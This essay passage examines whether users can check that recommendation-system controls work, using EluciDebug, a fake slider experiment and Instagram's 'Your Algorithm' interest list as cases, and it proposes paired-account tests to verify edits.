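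Changes are easiest to see when the items stay the same, as they do in EluciDebug. Someone who makes the bar for the word "ice" taller can check whether the messages that moved mention ice.

However, seeing a change doesn't show that a control does what its label says. The fake popularity slider did change the feed, and moving it back would probably have restored the earlier posts, so it could have passed a simple undo test. A better test would have been to compare the number of likes, which every post displayed, at the two ends of the slider. Few people are likely to have done this in a 60-second session.

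It is harder to tell whether the predictions are better. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes how the diabetes dashboard displays the change in accuracy after each retraining. Users can see obvious damage immediately, but the display doesn't confirm an improvement. Predictions about hockey messages and diabetes can at least be tested against correct answers, whereas a personal feed can only be judged by the user's opinion, which editing can influence.

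### Editing a list of interests on Instagram

Millions of people can now edit a list of the interests that a recommendation system has inferred about them. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced one such list, "Your Algorithm", for the app's short videos, called Reels. Users can see the topics that Instagram's AI predicts they like, remove some, add others, and name topics they want to see less of. The company released it first in the United States in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) reported that people still couldn't use it to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow.

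The list looks like an editable explanation, but users can't tell how sound it is. TechRadar's *Instagram just gave users algorithm control* notes that Instagram doesn't explain how its AI works out people's interests. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes several models that together produce the main feed's recommendations from input signals that change frequently. A short list of topics can at best summarise such a system.

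Meta's Chris Cox called the company's tool for steering Reels recommendations "quite powerful" in a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Meta is giving all US Instagram users control over the Reels algorithm*. Meta's *User Control*, a guide to its apps' settings, explains that people can use the tool to ask for more or less of a topic, but not how they could check the result.

In a brief test for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and later opened Reels. The first clip was tagged "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. The edit had apparently reached the recommendations, but the system had misjudged the video's content. Someone who checked only the tag would have thought the edit had worked. The tool also rejected "ads" as a topic to see less of but accepted "sponsored content". The reporter didn't measure whether the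 feed then contained less of it.

One clip is very little evidence that an edit worked, and even a careful user would struggle to tell. Suppose 20 of the 100 Reels she saw before adding "snowboarding" were about the sport, and 30 of the next 100 were. If each Reel were an independent draw, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. She will probably also watch the new snowboarding clips to the end, and Instagram takes viewing time into account. A lasting increase could therefore come from what she watched rather than the edit, or from a change Meta made to its models that week.

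A fairer test would use pairs of accounts with the same history and edit the interest list on only one account in each pair. Someone who didn't know which accounts had been edited would then count the snowboarding videos based on their content, not their tags. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) used controlled experiments to study how earlier activity affects the home feeds of YouTube, Reddit and X, and researchers could test interest list edits in a similar way.

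Instagram could make it much easier to check an edit's effect by ranking the same videos with and without the edit and showing the user both lists. Faster responses would also help, and MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026) reports that the company has begun testing new ways for people to choose what they see.

In an essay reposted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, acknowledged that "our sense of agency gets smaller" as recommendation software improves, which is the problem the list is meant to address. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends your algorithm to the main feed* predicts that people won't use the tool, but suggests that having the option quiets complaints. The experiment by Hsu and colleagues gives little support to the second claim, since people who ignored the slider were no more satisfied than people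 without one.

Some settings are much easier to check. Meta's apps also offer a feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and anyone can confirm that it works by looking at the names and dates. In December 2026, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that American teenagers could now opt out of Instagram's algorithm under a settlement over the harms of social media. Opting out doesn't let them correct what the system has inferred about their interests, but it may be easier for them to tell whether Instagram has done what they asked.
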